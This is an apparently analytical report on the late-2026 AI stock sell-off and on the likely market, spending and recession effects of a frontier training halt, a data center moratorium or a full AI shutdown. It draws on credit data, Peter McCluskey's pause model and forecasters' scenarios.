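On November 5, the largest losses were among companies that supply data center builders. Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), a rival of Nvidia, lost 17.3 percent, and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, lost 7.5 percent. CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centers and rents out the chips inside them, lost 9.8 percent after a similar fall the day before.

The companies that order the data centers did much better. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost between 2 and 4 percent. The S&P 500 lost more. Investors evidently expected limits on construction to slow hyperscalers' growth somewhat but not to do much damage to their existing businesses. Hyperscalers save money on cancelled projects and gain when computing capacity is scarce. They may also be able to build elsewhere.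 Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said on November 4 that every hyperscaler was considering whether it needed to build outside the United States.

Companies with little connection to AI had mixed results. Most shares were rising on the morning of November 5, and that afternoon four of the S&P 500's eleven sectors were up, including consumer staples, which had gained 1.5 percent. By the close, the losses were broad. Nvidia made up no more than about 8 percent of the index, so its fall accounts for at most three-quarters of a percentage point of the index's 4.4 percent drop.

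On November 20, most shares outside technology rose, including those of the food company General Mills and the homebuilder Lennar, while an index of chipmakers fell 10.7 percent. The day before, more than 90 percent of the companies in the S&P 500 had lost value, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026).

### Did the trouble reach lending?

The best test of a financial crisis is whether borrowers can still get money and at what interest rate. One measure is the spread, which is how much higher a company's interest rate is than the government's. Analysts quote it in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point.

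Spreads on investment-grade bonds rose only 11 basis points while the S&P 500 fell nearly 10 percent, according to EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026). That rise would add $1.1 million to the annual interest on $1 billion of new borrowing, a trivial amount for a large company. The average spread was a little under 90 basis points the day before the November 5 sell-off, based on Goldman's figures. In late 2008 it went above 600.

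Weaker borrowers were in more trouble. Yields on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the junk category, rose to more than 12 percentage points above those on government bonds. But most CCC borrowers have nothing to do with data centers, and high interest rates hurt them whatever happens to AI.

Lenders became more cautious about AI. Banks and loan investors asked for tougher terms on AI infrastructure, even for some projects that a hyperscaler had guaranteed, and some smaller cloud companies shelved bond sales, according to The Culled Criterion's *Credit Desks Cool on AI Debt After the Ballot Shock* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a Reuters report. SpaceX had to offer 8.3 percent on a $32 billion debt sale. But part of this caution came from the amount of borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had sold $67 billion of bonds in about a week before the election results, and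 Goldman was already warning that investors were struggling to absorb the supply.

Companies popular with investors could still raise money. Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest share offering ever and began trading on November 19, the day before the S&P 500 entered its correction.

Treasury bond prices also rose, as they usually do when shares fall. The yield on the 10-year bond, which falls when its price rises, went from 4.90 to 4.84 percent on November 5 and from 5.04 to 4.93 percent on November 20. Investors were buying government debt as a refuge. In March 2020, by contrast, investors needed cash so badly that they sold Treasury bonds too, and the Federal Reserve had to buy them.

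There was no sign of a comparable rescue in November 2026. In early December, investors widely expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates at its next meeting, which would be strange in the middle of a lending crisis. The Dow, which includes Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, fell only 1.9 percent on November 20, about half as much as the S&P 500. This is indirect evidence about the banks, but a collapse at either one would probably have dragged the Dow down further.

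Lending therefore held up well, but this was an easy test because almost every tenant was still paying rent and AI companies were still earning revenue. South Korea's exports reached a record $121.6 billion in November, more than double the figure a year earlier, largely because of demand for chips. A full shutdown would cut off the payments that lenders rely on, so the calm in November is weak evidence of how they would cope with one.

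### How much of the fall came from the vote?

The worst day of the sell-off was November 5, although the main election results had been known since the previous morning. The election could still have caused the sell-off despite this delay. Investors may have needed a day to work out what each governor had promised, and McCormick's remarks and Ives's new forecast helped them estimate the lost orders. Vistra and Vertiv fell on November 4, which also suggests that investors who specialize in power and data centers understood the news first.

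But other news also moved markets on November 5. The chip designers Qualcomm and Arm each fell about 11 percent after technology companies reported weak earnings. Oil prices recovered part of the previous day's fall, which reduced hopes of lower inflation. Tesla and SpaceX also fell, partly because Elon Musk had donated heavily to Republicans and might face investigations by the new Congress. Their losses count as technology losses but have little to do with data centers.

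Comparing exposed companies with the whole market roughly removes some of this noise. Nvidia lost about 12 percent over November 4 and 5, about 9 points more than the S&P 500, which lost 2.8 percent. Vistra and Vertiv are clearer evidence of the vote's effect, because they fell 14 and 13 percent on a day when the market rose, before the weak earnings and the sell-off in Asia. Those two falls are hard to explain without the vote, but Thursday's 4.4 percent fall in the index probably had several causes.

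The case for blaming voters for the November 20 correction is much weaker. The seven-day losing streak that led to it began on November 12, the day Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned amid a scandal over whether the company's advanced chips had reached China. *BNP Paribas sees 'panic selling'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also mentions higher borrowing costs and Trump's threat to tax companies that build data centers abroad, along with worries about slower construction.

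*Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify* (Rennison, 2026) described worries that had built up over several weeks. Investors first doubted that future profits would justify so much borrowing, and the midterms then raised the prospect of new obstacles to construction. Company results pointed to supply chain shortages, and the trouble at Nvidia added to the worries. In this account, the vote worsened an existing problem, which fits the index levels better than the idea that voters caused the correction.

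Nvidia also contributed a good deal to the recovery. Associated Press' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026) named Huang's surprise return as one of the main causes. The restrictions voters had approved were still in place, so a policy reversal can't explain the rise in shares.

AI stocks also fell on December 4, this time for a commercial reason. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was falling behind its internal revenue targets for the quarter. By mid-afternoon CoreWeave had lost 12 percent, more than on November 5, and Nvidia had lost nearly as much as it had then, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). One report of disappointing sales can apparently lower some AI shares about as much as a national backlash against data centers.

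### What the sell-off implies about a halt

Share prices move when investors change their minds about what is likely, so the size of a fall depends on two things: how much more likely the bad outcome has become, and how much it would cost. If investors are close to neutral about risk,

fall in price ≈ rise in probability × loss if it happens

An investor who thinks statewide moratoriums would cut a company's value by 20 percent will pay about 6 percent less for its shares if they raise their estimate of the chance of moratoriums from 10 to 40 percent. The 6 percent drop alone doesn't show whether investors feared a small loss that had become very likely or a large loss that remained unlikely.

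The table shows how much the S&P 500 would lose if limits went from impossible to certain, under different guesses about how much the vote changed their odds. The estimates rest on the assumption that the vote alone caused the index's 2.8 percent fall between Election Day and November 5.

| Rise in the probability of limits | Implied loss from the limits themselves |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 28% |
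| 30 percentage points | 9% |
| 60 percentage points | 5% |

Nobody published a reliable measure of how the odds changed, so we can't tell from the sell-off which row is right. The 2.8 percent figure is also uncertain, because hopes of lower tariffs and cheaper oil may have hidden part of the damage, while weak earnings may have exaggerated it. Polls before the election had also given investors some warning, so share prices would already have reflected whatever they expected.

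Even the correct row would show how markets reacted to a weaker policy than a halt. Investors were pricing in limits on some construction in some states, which companies could avoid by moving projects. A national data center moratorium would prevent them from doing that within the United States and would probably cost suppliers much more. A full shutdown would also eliminate revenue from existing models. The cost of a halt could therefore exceed the fall in November.

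It also isn't a lower bound for every kind of halt. A frontier training halt with a high threshold would let companies keep building data centers to run existing models, and if demand for those models kept growing, Nvidia could lose fewer orders than under a strict moratorium. The halt would be worse for a company like Anthropic, whose value depends on expected improvements in its models. The events of November can't show how large that loss would be, because nobody had made it harder to train a model.

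The sell-off is better evidence about who would lose from limits on construction. The same pattern appeared in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed nearly as well as leading American ones and, by the company's account, cost very little to train. Investors feared that AI would need fewer chips. On January 27, Nvidia fell 17 percent and lost almost $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Vistra fell 28 percent, while Microsoft fell about 2 percent and Meta rose.

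The wider market fell much less than in November 2026. The S&P 500 lost 1.5 percent and the Dow rose, even though Nvidia's fall was almost twice as large as on November 5. One reason may be that cheaper AI would have helped the companies that use it, whereas limits on construction help few companies other than the owners of existing data centers. AI-related companies had also become a larger part of the market by 2026, and investors were more nervous about debt and interest rates.

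The DeepSeek sell-off also shows that a fall in share prices can be a poor forecast. The hyperscalers did not cut their orders, and within weeks several announced higher capital expenditure for 2025. By that summer Nvidia's shares were at a record again. The November sell-off could prove just as poor a guide, since some analysts thought political resistance might deflate an AI bubble without bursting it. But DeepSeek changed only what investors thought companies would want to build, and companies were still free to build as much as they had planned. If the new governors carry out their promises after taking office, some companies won't be allowed to do that.

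## How much spending and share value would different kinds of halt remove?

The November 2026 votes threatened data center construction. A frontier training halt would leave construction legal but ban using the finished data centers to train frontier models, so its cost depends on how much computing power AI companies devote to that training.

### What AI companies use their chips for

OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and development (R&D) and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026). Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, most of it on R&D and less than a third on serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

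In 2024, OpenAI used most of its R&D computing for research and experiments rather than for the final training runs that produce a finished model. A ban on training runs above a certain size could therefore leave much of this work legal, though companies would have less reason to pay for experiments that could no longer lead to a larger model.

Epoch AI's estimates imply that the five leading developers used between 38 and 51 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch measures computing in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. By its median estimates, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's AI division together used about 6.1 million. Epoch's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the number operating worldwide at about 16 million, or 12 million if companies take longer to install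 new chips. If half to two-thirds of the five developers' computing went to R&D, frontier R&D took between a fifth and a third of the world's AI computing.

Much of the rest probably runs smaller developers' models, models that anyone can download, and the recommender systems that choose which ads and posts people see. Outside estimates put recommender systems at about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025. A halt to frontier training would not directly affect these uses.

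Companies don't report capex by purpose, because they can buy the same chips for either use. Worldwide AI capex was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026. Applying the computing shares to that total gives very roughly $200 billion to $330 billion a year for frontier R&D.

### Moving chips from training to inference

Chips bought for training can usually serve customers instead, because training and inference both consist mostly of the same kind of multiplication. In training, a model makes predictions, and the chips calculate how wrong each one was and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Inference needs only the prediction step. A large training run uses many thousands of chips that constantly exchange results for weeks, while a much smaller group can run each copy of the model, so some of the expensive networking between chips would go to waste if training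 stopped.

If a halt freed some chips, other customers would probably take many of them, but they would pay less because a fifth or more of the world's AI computing capacity would become available at once. Capacity already moves quickly between companies. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100 equivalents that belonged to its competitor xAI. Customers were also short of capacity, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of the year. Epoch AI attributes that rise mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

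Some developers could cut their computing spending soon after a training ban. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, or 58 percent of its revenue, and $5 billion of that was under short-term commitments (Dina 2026, *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*). If about $6 billion went to R&D, Anthropic could save most of that amount by letting the short-term contracts lapse. Its payments to SpaceX, which now owns xAI, could reach $3.1 billion a month, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice (Fried 2026, *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*). The companies that rent out the chips would then lose that revenue, and smaller cloud companies would find the loss harder to absorb than Amazon or Google would.

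### What each halt would stop

| | Current AI revenue | New orders | Existing debt | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training halt | Continues | Fall sharply at first | Mostly safe, except for weaker landlords | Falls most for AI developers |
| Data center moratorium | Continues, perhaps at higher prices | End for new sites, continue for replacement chips | Safe on finished buildings, at risk on unfinished ones | Falls most for suppliers |
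| Full shutdown | Ends for advanced models | Nearly stop | At risk wherever AI revenue pays the rent | Disappears for advanced models |

**Frontier training halt.** Orders for new chips would fall by a larger percentage than the use of existing ones, because companies order chips mainly to cover growth. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing, 25 of them used for frontier R&D, and companies plan to triple the total in a year, as they did in 2025, so they order 200 more. A halt would free the 25 units for other uses, and the number companies still needed to order would depend on how fast those uses grew from their current 75 units.

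| Other uses of AI computing | Units needed | Units ordered | Change in orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple | 225 | 125 | −38% |
| Double | 150 | 50 | −75% |
| Grow by a third | 100 | 0 | −100% |

If spending fell in proportion, the case in the first row would remove about $375 billion from worldwide capex of $1 trillion. The example exaggerates the fall somewhat, because companies would still have to honor some existing contracts and replace worn-out chips, and cheaper computing would attract new customers. In the first row, orders would also start growing again from the following year. But the differences between the rows show that the loss depends heavily on whether demand for existing models keeps growing.

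There is evidence that customers would buy more of the existing models during a halt. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year, but Fried reports that those customers spent less than 0.1 percent of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. They could use far more of the existing models before the cost became a serious burden. But demand also seems to respond to model quality. Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter after more than doubling in the second, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) links the slowdown partly to a period when its models compared less well with competitors'. A halt that applied to every developer would remove that problem, but it would also leave customers with no new abilities to pay for.

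**Data center moratorium.** A moratorium would end orders for new buildings, cooling systems and power connections, but owners could still replace old chips in existing data centers. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Nvidia's GB200 provides about 75 percent more computing than the H100 for the same power. Replacing H100s with GB200s could therefore increase a data center's computing by that much without a larger power supply, if its cooling were adequate. Nvidia would keep some of its sales, while a company that mainly equips new sites would lose most of its business.

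AI developers would keep their revenue but might pay more for computing. Anthropic plans to replace its short-term contracts with cheaper long-term capacity as new data centers open, but a moratorium could keep many of them from opening. Many of the companies charging the higher prices would be hyperscalers, since Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI computing, according to Epoch AI.

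**Full shutdown.** Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, and a full shutdown would end all of that income. Many of its customers pay by usage and have promised nothing for future years, but Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments in its computing contracts. Fried puts these commitments at $637 billion. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, gives about $800 billion, and most of the difference is probably $161 billion of leases on Google's AI chips through Broadcom.

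Anthropic could still pay its bills for a while. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and has since raised $81 billion from its share listing. That money would cover more than five years of computing at the third quarter's rate, but only about a quarter of the $800 billion. Its computing bills would also rise as new capacity arrived. If Anthropic defaulted, much of the loss would fall on Broadcom, which in October agreed to cover losses on a further $63 billion chip lease. Deliveries under that lease don't start until 2027, so an earlier halt would leave time to cancel or renegotiate some of it.

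How far the damage spread would depend on the definition of "advanced models". Meta's recommender systems are large models with the same basic design as chatbots. A shutdown that covered them would threaten the advertising income that makes Meta's debt safe. A shutdown limited to general-purpose AI would leave most of that income alone, but it would idle enough chips to replace new orders for a long time.

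### Why share prices fall further than spending

Capex is spending in a single year, while a share price reflects profits that investors expect for decades. If a company's profit grows at a steady rate, a standard formula for its value is

value = next year's profit ÷ (required return − growth rate)

A company that expects $10 billion of profit next year is worth $250 billion if investors demand a 9 percent annual return for holding its shares and expect growth of 5 percent a year. If a halt lowers expected growth to 3 percent, the company is worth $167 billion, a third less, even though next year's profit is the same.

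Anthropic is an extreme case. Investors were discussing a value of $1.5 trillion to $1.7 trillion in late October, according to Parekh. Its adjusted operating profit in the third quarter was 11 percent of revenue, or about $1.9 billion. Ten years of profit at that rate would be about $75 billion, or 5 percent of $1.5 trillion, so the other 95 percent depends on growth.

A training halt could raise Anthropic's profit at first. If Anthropic stopped paying $6 billion a quarter for R&D computing and kept all its customers, its profit would quadruple to nearly $8 billion a quarter, or about $31 billion a year. But an investor who wanted a 10 percent return and expected no growth would pay only about $310 billion for the company, so it would lose about four-fifths of its value. Sales of existing models could still grow, which would reduce the loss. But competitors with similar models might cut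 their prices, and minimum payments would prevent Anthropic from saving the full $6 billion a quarter for long.

Anthropic describes its own prospects in roughly the same way. In Mowshowitz's reading of its filing, the company's core plan is to use AI to develop better AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A halt to frontier training would ban much of that plan.

### A model of a two-year pause

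The most detailed estimate of what a halt would do to share prices is Peter McCluskey's, published on Bayesian Investor on May 31, 2026. He made it to protect his own investments and to predict how much political opposition a pause would face. He owns AI-related shares and has donated to groups preparing for a pause, so his interests conflict.

In his scenario, governments decide in late 2027, after job losses and serious accidents, that AI is slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. From the start of 2028, an international agency restricts data centers above a threshold that roughly matches the best AI released in 2026. Spending on training falls by 90 percent, and AI capabilities improve at a fifth of their previous pace. Existing models keep running, so this is a frontier training halt. He also allows for a 15 percent slowdown in other high-performance computing, because regulators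 can't perfectly separate harmless research from the research they want to stop. Development resumes in 2030 under moderate regulation, at half the pace it would have had without regulation.

In the central result, the S&P 500 falls 27.8 percent immediately and is still down 17.6 percent a year later.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
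| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Other companies | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

Shares in companies outside AI fall at first because investors become more cautious and some who borrowed to buy shares have to sell. The shares recover almost completely within a year. McCluskey also expects that with a pause, interest rates would be about 7 percent in 2029 instead of 11 percent, because AI companies would borrow less and the economy would grow more slowly.

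He then varied his assumptions one at a time. The table gives the immediate change in the S&P 500.

| Assumption | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | −22.5% | −31.8% |
| How much of AI's near-term value needs new training | −22.2% | −31.2% |
| How fast the supply of computing could grow | −24.1% | −30.8% |
| How strict regulation is after the pause | −24.5% | −30.3% |
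| How long the pause lasts (one to four years) | −27.5% | −29.6% |
| How many easy tasks are left for AI to take over | −27.1% | −28.4% |

When he varied the first two together, the loss ranged from 18.9 to 35.9 percent. This range is narrower than the real uncertainty, because every version keeps his most ambitious assumptions about what would happen without a pause.

### How far to trust it

In McCluskey's scenario without a pause, US growth rises gradually to 30 percent a year by 2040 and annual AI revenue reaches $200 trillion, nearly twice what the world produces today. The growth path is his guess at what markets will believe in 2028, so it can be useful even if it is a poor forecast. But investors didn't seem to believe it in late 2026, when the yield on 10-year Treasury bonds was about 5 percent. That yield is hard to reconcile with interest rates of 11 percent in 2029. If investors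 expect less from AI than McCluskey assumes when a halt begins, they would lose less from the halt.

The model's "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.51 trillion is plainly wrong, since it is more than ten times the value of the entire index in the same model. In the sector table, the four AI sectors lose only $15.8 trillion. The larger number is almost exactly 7.5 times the model's estimate of lost AI revenue, $111.93 trillion in present value. McCluskey's code may therefore have multiplied many years of revenue by a price-to-sales ratio, which should be applied to a single year's revenue. The sector losses are far too small to have come from this number, so the mistake probably doesn't affect the 27.8 percent.

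In McCluskey's revenue figures, the pause costs AI companies about $543 trillion by 2040, before discounting. Less than half a percent of that falls in 2028 and 2029, the years of the pause, and about 70 percent falls in 2038 to 2040. By then development has been legal again for years, but stricter regulation has kept growth lower and the difference has compounded. This may be why the length of the pause hardly matters in the sensitivity table. The result is therefore better read as the cost of lasting government control of AI development than as the cost of two lost years. If investors trusted a government to lift a short halt completely, shares might fall much less.

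He also assumes that share prices before the pause are not a bubble. If they are, prices could fall by more than he estimates, while the part of the fall caused by the halt is smaller than his estimate. For example, suppose an index stands at 100, its companies' realistic prospects justify only 80, and a halt lowers that justified value to 65. The index could fall by 35 points. Voters would probably blame the halt for the whole fall, but 20 of those points would have been lost eventually without it.

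Readers of the post objected that it treats the stock market as the economy. That is partly fair, because McCluskey set out to estimate near-term economic effects, but his main results are share prices and interest rates, and he gives no figure for lost jobs. Another objection is that investors who leave AI would buy other shares, some of which had fallen as AI shares rose. That could keep the loss for companies outside AI below 12 percent, and many of them rose on November 20 while chipmakers fell. But this buying wouldn't protect the index as a whole from a large loss, because AI companies would still be worth less, and departing investors would have sold their AI shares at lower prices.

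Several of his results don't depend on explosive growth. AI developers and chipmakers should lose a larger share of their value than hyperscalers, and companies outside AI should recover most of their losses if lending holds up. The order of the sectors also broadly fits what happened in November and after DeepSeek's release in January 2025. Leaving out the developers, most of which are not yet in the S&P 500, only reduces the immediate fall from 27.8 to 26 percent. If shares of companies outside AI didn't fall at all, the total in his sector table would drop by 22 percent.

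### Estimates with weaker assumptions

A simpler calculation uses current share prices instead of a forecast for 2040. Under the earlier illustrative assumptions about how much of each company's value comes from AI, 21 to 28 percent of the S&P 500's value depends on AI, and a full shutdown would remove all of that. A frontier training halt would remove only the part that depends on new training, which is 25, 50 or 80 percent under McCluskey's low, medium and high settings.

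| Halt | Loss in the S&P 500 | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Training halt, 25% of AI value needs new training | 5–7% | $3–5 trillion |
| Training halt, 50% | 11–14% | $7–9 trillion |
| Training halt, 80% | 17–22% | $11–15 trillion |
| Full shutdown | 21–28% | $14–18 trillion |

These estimates exclude any losses from panic. If shares in companies outside AI also fell by 12 percent, as in McCluskey's model, that would add roughly 6 percentage points to the initial drop. On the medium setting, a training halt would then cause a fall of 17 to 20 percent, which is well below his figure of 27.8 percent but still a severe correction.

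A data center moratorium doesn't fit this calculation, because it would move some value from suppliers to the owners of existing data centers. If a national moratorium cut the value of semiconductor companies in half and that of hyperscalers by a tenth, the total in McCluskey's sector table would fall by about 9 percent. The hyperscalers' loss is the most uncertain assumption in this estimate, and they are by far the largest AI sector in the table. If they lost nothing, the total would fall by less than 6 percent.

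Opponents of a pause often worry about a larger, slower loss. Some compare pausing AI now to pausing electricity in 1880, before anyone could list the industries that would depend on it. If AI eventually drives most economic growth, a long halt would cost far more than any of these estimates. One reply is that existing models would continue to raise growth for years as companies adapted them to robots and other uses. How long that could last is uncertain, but it makes the electricity comparison much weaker for a two-year training halt than for a permanent shutdown. Some possible harms, such as delays in medical research, would fall on patients and barely affect share prices.

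## Would a halt cause a recession or a financial crisis?

Besides causing losses for shareholders, a halt could reduce output and employment. Furman's November simulation estimates how the end of the AI boom in general would affect both. He ran FRB/US, a model Federal Reserve staff have used for forecasts and policy analysis since 1996. In his main result, growth slows for two years without a recession.

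### Running the boom backwards

FRB/US has 284 equations covering households, businesses, government, trade and financial markets. Economists estimated about 60 of them from decades of data, and the rest include definitions and accounting rules. To measure the effect of an event, an economist solves the equations once with the event and once without it, then compares the results.

Furman simulated the above-trend spending on data centers and their equipment, with three-quarters of it going to imports. He assumed that the Federal Reserve would follow the model's usual rule, raising interest rates gradually when inflation is too high or the economy is producing more than it can sustain. People in the simulation form their expectations from past data, so they don't spend more today in anticipation of what AI will be able to do.

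In the simulation, the boom raises GDP by 0.6 percent. The buildout accounts for about half of that and lowers unemployment by about 0.1 percentage point. If above-trend spending levels off at 1.6 percent of GDP, up from 1.3 percent in the third quarter, the buildout's effect on GDP grows to about 0.45 percent by the end of 2028.

The model is nearly symmetric, so ending the boom has roughly the opposite effect, but faster. If the data center boom ended and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second. The OECD expects the US economy to grow 2.4 percent in 2027, according to 东方财富网's *经合组织上调今明两年全球增长预期* (2026). Growth half a point lower would be 1.9 percent.

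The effect is so small partly because the Federal Reserve adjusts interest rates. The boom arrived when the economy was already near full employment, so in the simulation the Federal Reserve raises rates and house building falls. When the boom ends, rates fall and house building partly recovers.

Furman describes FRB/US as one of several models that economists should consult, and he asks whether the symmetric result is the right prediction. One reason for doubt came up when he discussed AI with the economists Paul Krugman and Jared Bernstein on November 12. According to Raw Story's *‘Terrifies me’* (2026), he said his deepest fear was that a recession would be when AI-related layoffs stick. A company that could replace some of its staff with AI may put off doing so while business is good. If it lays them off in a recession, it may never rehire them, and a boom has no comparable effect in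 the opposite direction.

This fear applies mainly to a frontier training halt, which would leave employers with the models they already have. After a full shutdown, companies would have to hire people to do work they had given to AI. That would limit the rise in unemployment but lower productivity.

Other economists' similar estimates mostly agree with Furman's. Byron Gangnes of the University of Hawaiʻi estimated that without AI investment and the rise in AI shares, US growth over the past year would have been between half a percentage point and just over one point lower, according to UH News' *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom* (2026). He concluded that the country would probably not have been in recession. But he thinks a sudden collapse in AI shares could cause one by cutting household spending and disrupting companies' investment plans at the same time.

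Menzie Chinn reached much the same view in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). Consumer spending had grown 2.5 percent over the year to the third quarter, and he found that losing $3 trillion of share wealth would slow that growth but not shrink GDP. He called this "a sort of consensus", but added that a disorderly fall in markets would raise uncertainty, which also makes people spend less.

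### Would customers keep buying?

Vicky Redwood, chief economic adviser at the research firm Capital Economics, reached a similar estimate with a simpler calculation. She calculated that rising AI investment had added 0.3 percentage points to US growth in 2025, so growth would slow by about that much once investment stopped rising. She expects investment to grow more slowly in 2027 and fall by about 10 percent in 2028, which might take a further 0.1 percent off GDP (Ma 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). She also expects a fall in share prices to reduce household spending, lowering GDP by around 0.4 percent.

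Her colleague Stephen Brown thinks a recession is unlikely as long as demand for AI services stays firm, according to EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026). Data centers take a long time to build, and a developer with customers waiting has good reason to finish one even if it cancels the next. The decline in investment would then take years. Few American jobs would be at risk, because much of the equipment comes from abroad and technology companies have done little hiring.

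Data center spending could decline slowly even if companies announced far fewer new projects. Brandsaas and Garcia, who are on the Federal Reserve's staff, calculated that data center investment would still be $360 billion in 2027 if companies announced new projects at only a quarter of their 2024–2025 pace. That is almost the same as the annual rate the two had forecast for the second quarter of 2026.

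A frontier training halt would probably meet Brown's condition. In the conversation that Krugman published in *bubbel trubbel* (2026), Furman compared improving AI models to cars whose speed has gone from 200 to 1,000 miles an hour. Racing drivers want the latest car, but the old one is fine for most people. If he is right, customers would keep paying for existing models, and developers would keep finishing data centers to run them. Orders for later years would be much less secure.

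Under a data center moratorium, customers would still want AI, but companies might not be allowed to meet the demand. Brown lists restrictions on data centers as a separate risk to investment. Most of the spending would decline gradually if builders could finish the projects they had started, but if they had to stop at once, the economy would lose in a few weeks the construction work that Brown expects to taper off over years.

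A full shutdown fails the condition immediately. In Redwood's figures, a 10 percent fall in AI investment takes 0.1 percent off GDP. Scaling that up to a complete stop gives a direct loss of roughly 1 percent, though she did not make that estimate herself and doesn't expect an abrupt collapse. The loss could be larger, because a complete stop would also bankrupt suppliers that could survive a 10 percent fall.

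### The case that a recession would follow

Van Nieuwerburgh said in a Columbia Business School article, "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers." AI infrastructure was driving nearly all observed growth by late 2025, according to the article. Deutsche Bank had also argued in September 2025 that AI spending was keeping the country out of recession (Fortune, 2025). Both claims probably have the same weaknesses as Sacks's 75 percent figure.

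His remark is more convincing about a sudden stop than about an economy that never had the boom. Many of the electricians who now work on data centers would have spent the past two years on other projects if nobody had built them. But if the government closed the data center sites tomorrow, those electricians would be out of work until they found new jobs, and they would spend less in the meantime.

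In October 2025, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics modelled a technology downturn in which investment slowed and share prices fell together. In that scenario, US growth dropped to 0.8 percent in 2026, which the firm's lead economist, Adam Slater, called "flirting with recession" (Fortune, 2025). No such downturn came in 2026. The AI boom has grown a great deal since October 2025, so the same exercise would probably give a worse result now.

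Krugman (2026) makes the most confident prediction of a recession. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, he argues from the history of burst bubbles that the end of an AI bubble would "almost surely" cause one, probably worse than the 2001 recession that followed the internet boom. He expects unemployment to stay high for several years even if the recession is short. The 2001 recession ended in November of that year, but unemployment kept rising until June 2003.

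Furman replied that stock market busts alone rarely cause recessions. The S&P 500 fell by about a third in a few months in 1987 and by about a quarter in 2022, and no recession followed either time. But the industry that had led the market up did not collapse in those cases. In 2001, companies cut investment in computers and telecom equipment while share prices were falling, and a severe halt would also reduce both investment and share prices. "Almost surely" is too strong for a training halt that let companies keep building, but it is reasonable for a full shutdown.

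### What official forecasters found

In a downside scenario the OECD published on December 4, 2026, energy prices stay high, share prices fall further around the world, and investors demand higher returns for taking risks. World growth would be 0.7 percentage point lower in 2027 and 0.6 point lower in 2028, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OECD lifts 2026 global growth to 3.2%* (2026). That would leave world growth at about 2.6 percent in 2027. The OECD's chief economist, Stefano Scarpetta, called this *‘A Pretty Doom and Gloom Scenario’* (Common Dreams, 2026). Some of the damage comes from energy prices, so the 0.7 point overstates what a fall in AI shares alone would do. But the scenario doesn't include any ban, such as a halt to frontier AI.

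The IMF expects the US economy to grow 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027, even though it assumes the boom in AI demand will moderate (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). The IMF therefore sees a gradual slowdown in AI demand as compatible with ordinary growth.

Mitra and Rapach (2026), two economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, looked only at household spending in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*. For falls in the S&P 500 of 25, 35 and 50 percent, they project declines in consumer spending that are large by historical standards. They also find that spending has become more sensitive to the stock market over time.

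Households now cut their spending less for each dollar of wealth they lose than they did in 2000, but a 10 percent fall in the market costs them more dollars because they own far more shares. In Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026), Chinn cites evidence that they cut spending by 3.4 cents for each dollar lost in 2000 but by only 2.6 cents in 2019. Shares make up 31 percent of their net worth, up from 26 percent in 2000.

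Households probably own around $60 trillion in shares and funds now, up from $51 trillion in mid-2025. At 2.6 cents per dollar, the Atlanta economists' three market falls would have roughly these effects on annual consumer spending of $22.5 trillion:

| Fall in share prices | Household loss | Fall in consumer spending |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $15 trillion | 1.7% |
| 35% | $21 trillion | 2.4% |
| 50% | $30 trillion | 3.5% |

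The published scenario closest to a halt comes from Bloomberg, whose analyst Ana Galvao described it to the Chinese business newspaper Yicai for *全球经济面临哪些AI风险？* (2026). In this scenario, US shares fall 20 percent, uncertainty rises sharply, companies pay more to borrow, and data center investment pauses. World GDP is 1.3 percent lower in the first year, a loss of about $1.6 trillion, and US growth nearly stalls. Galvao said the losses could be larger if banks stopped working normally.

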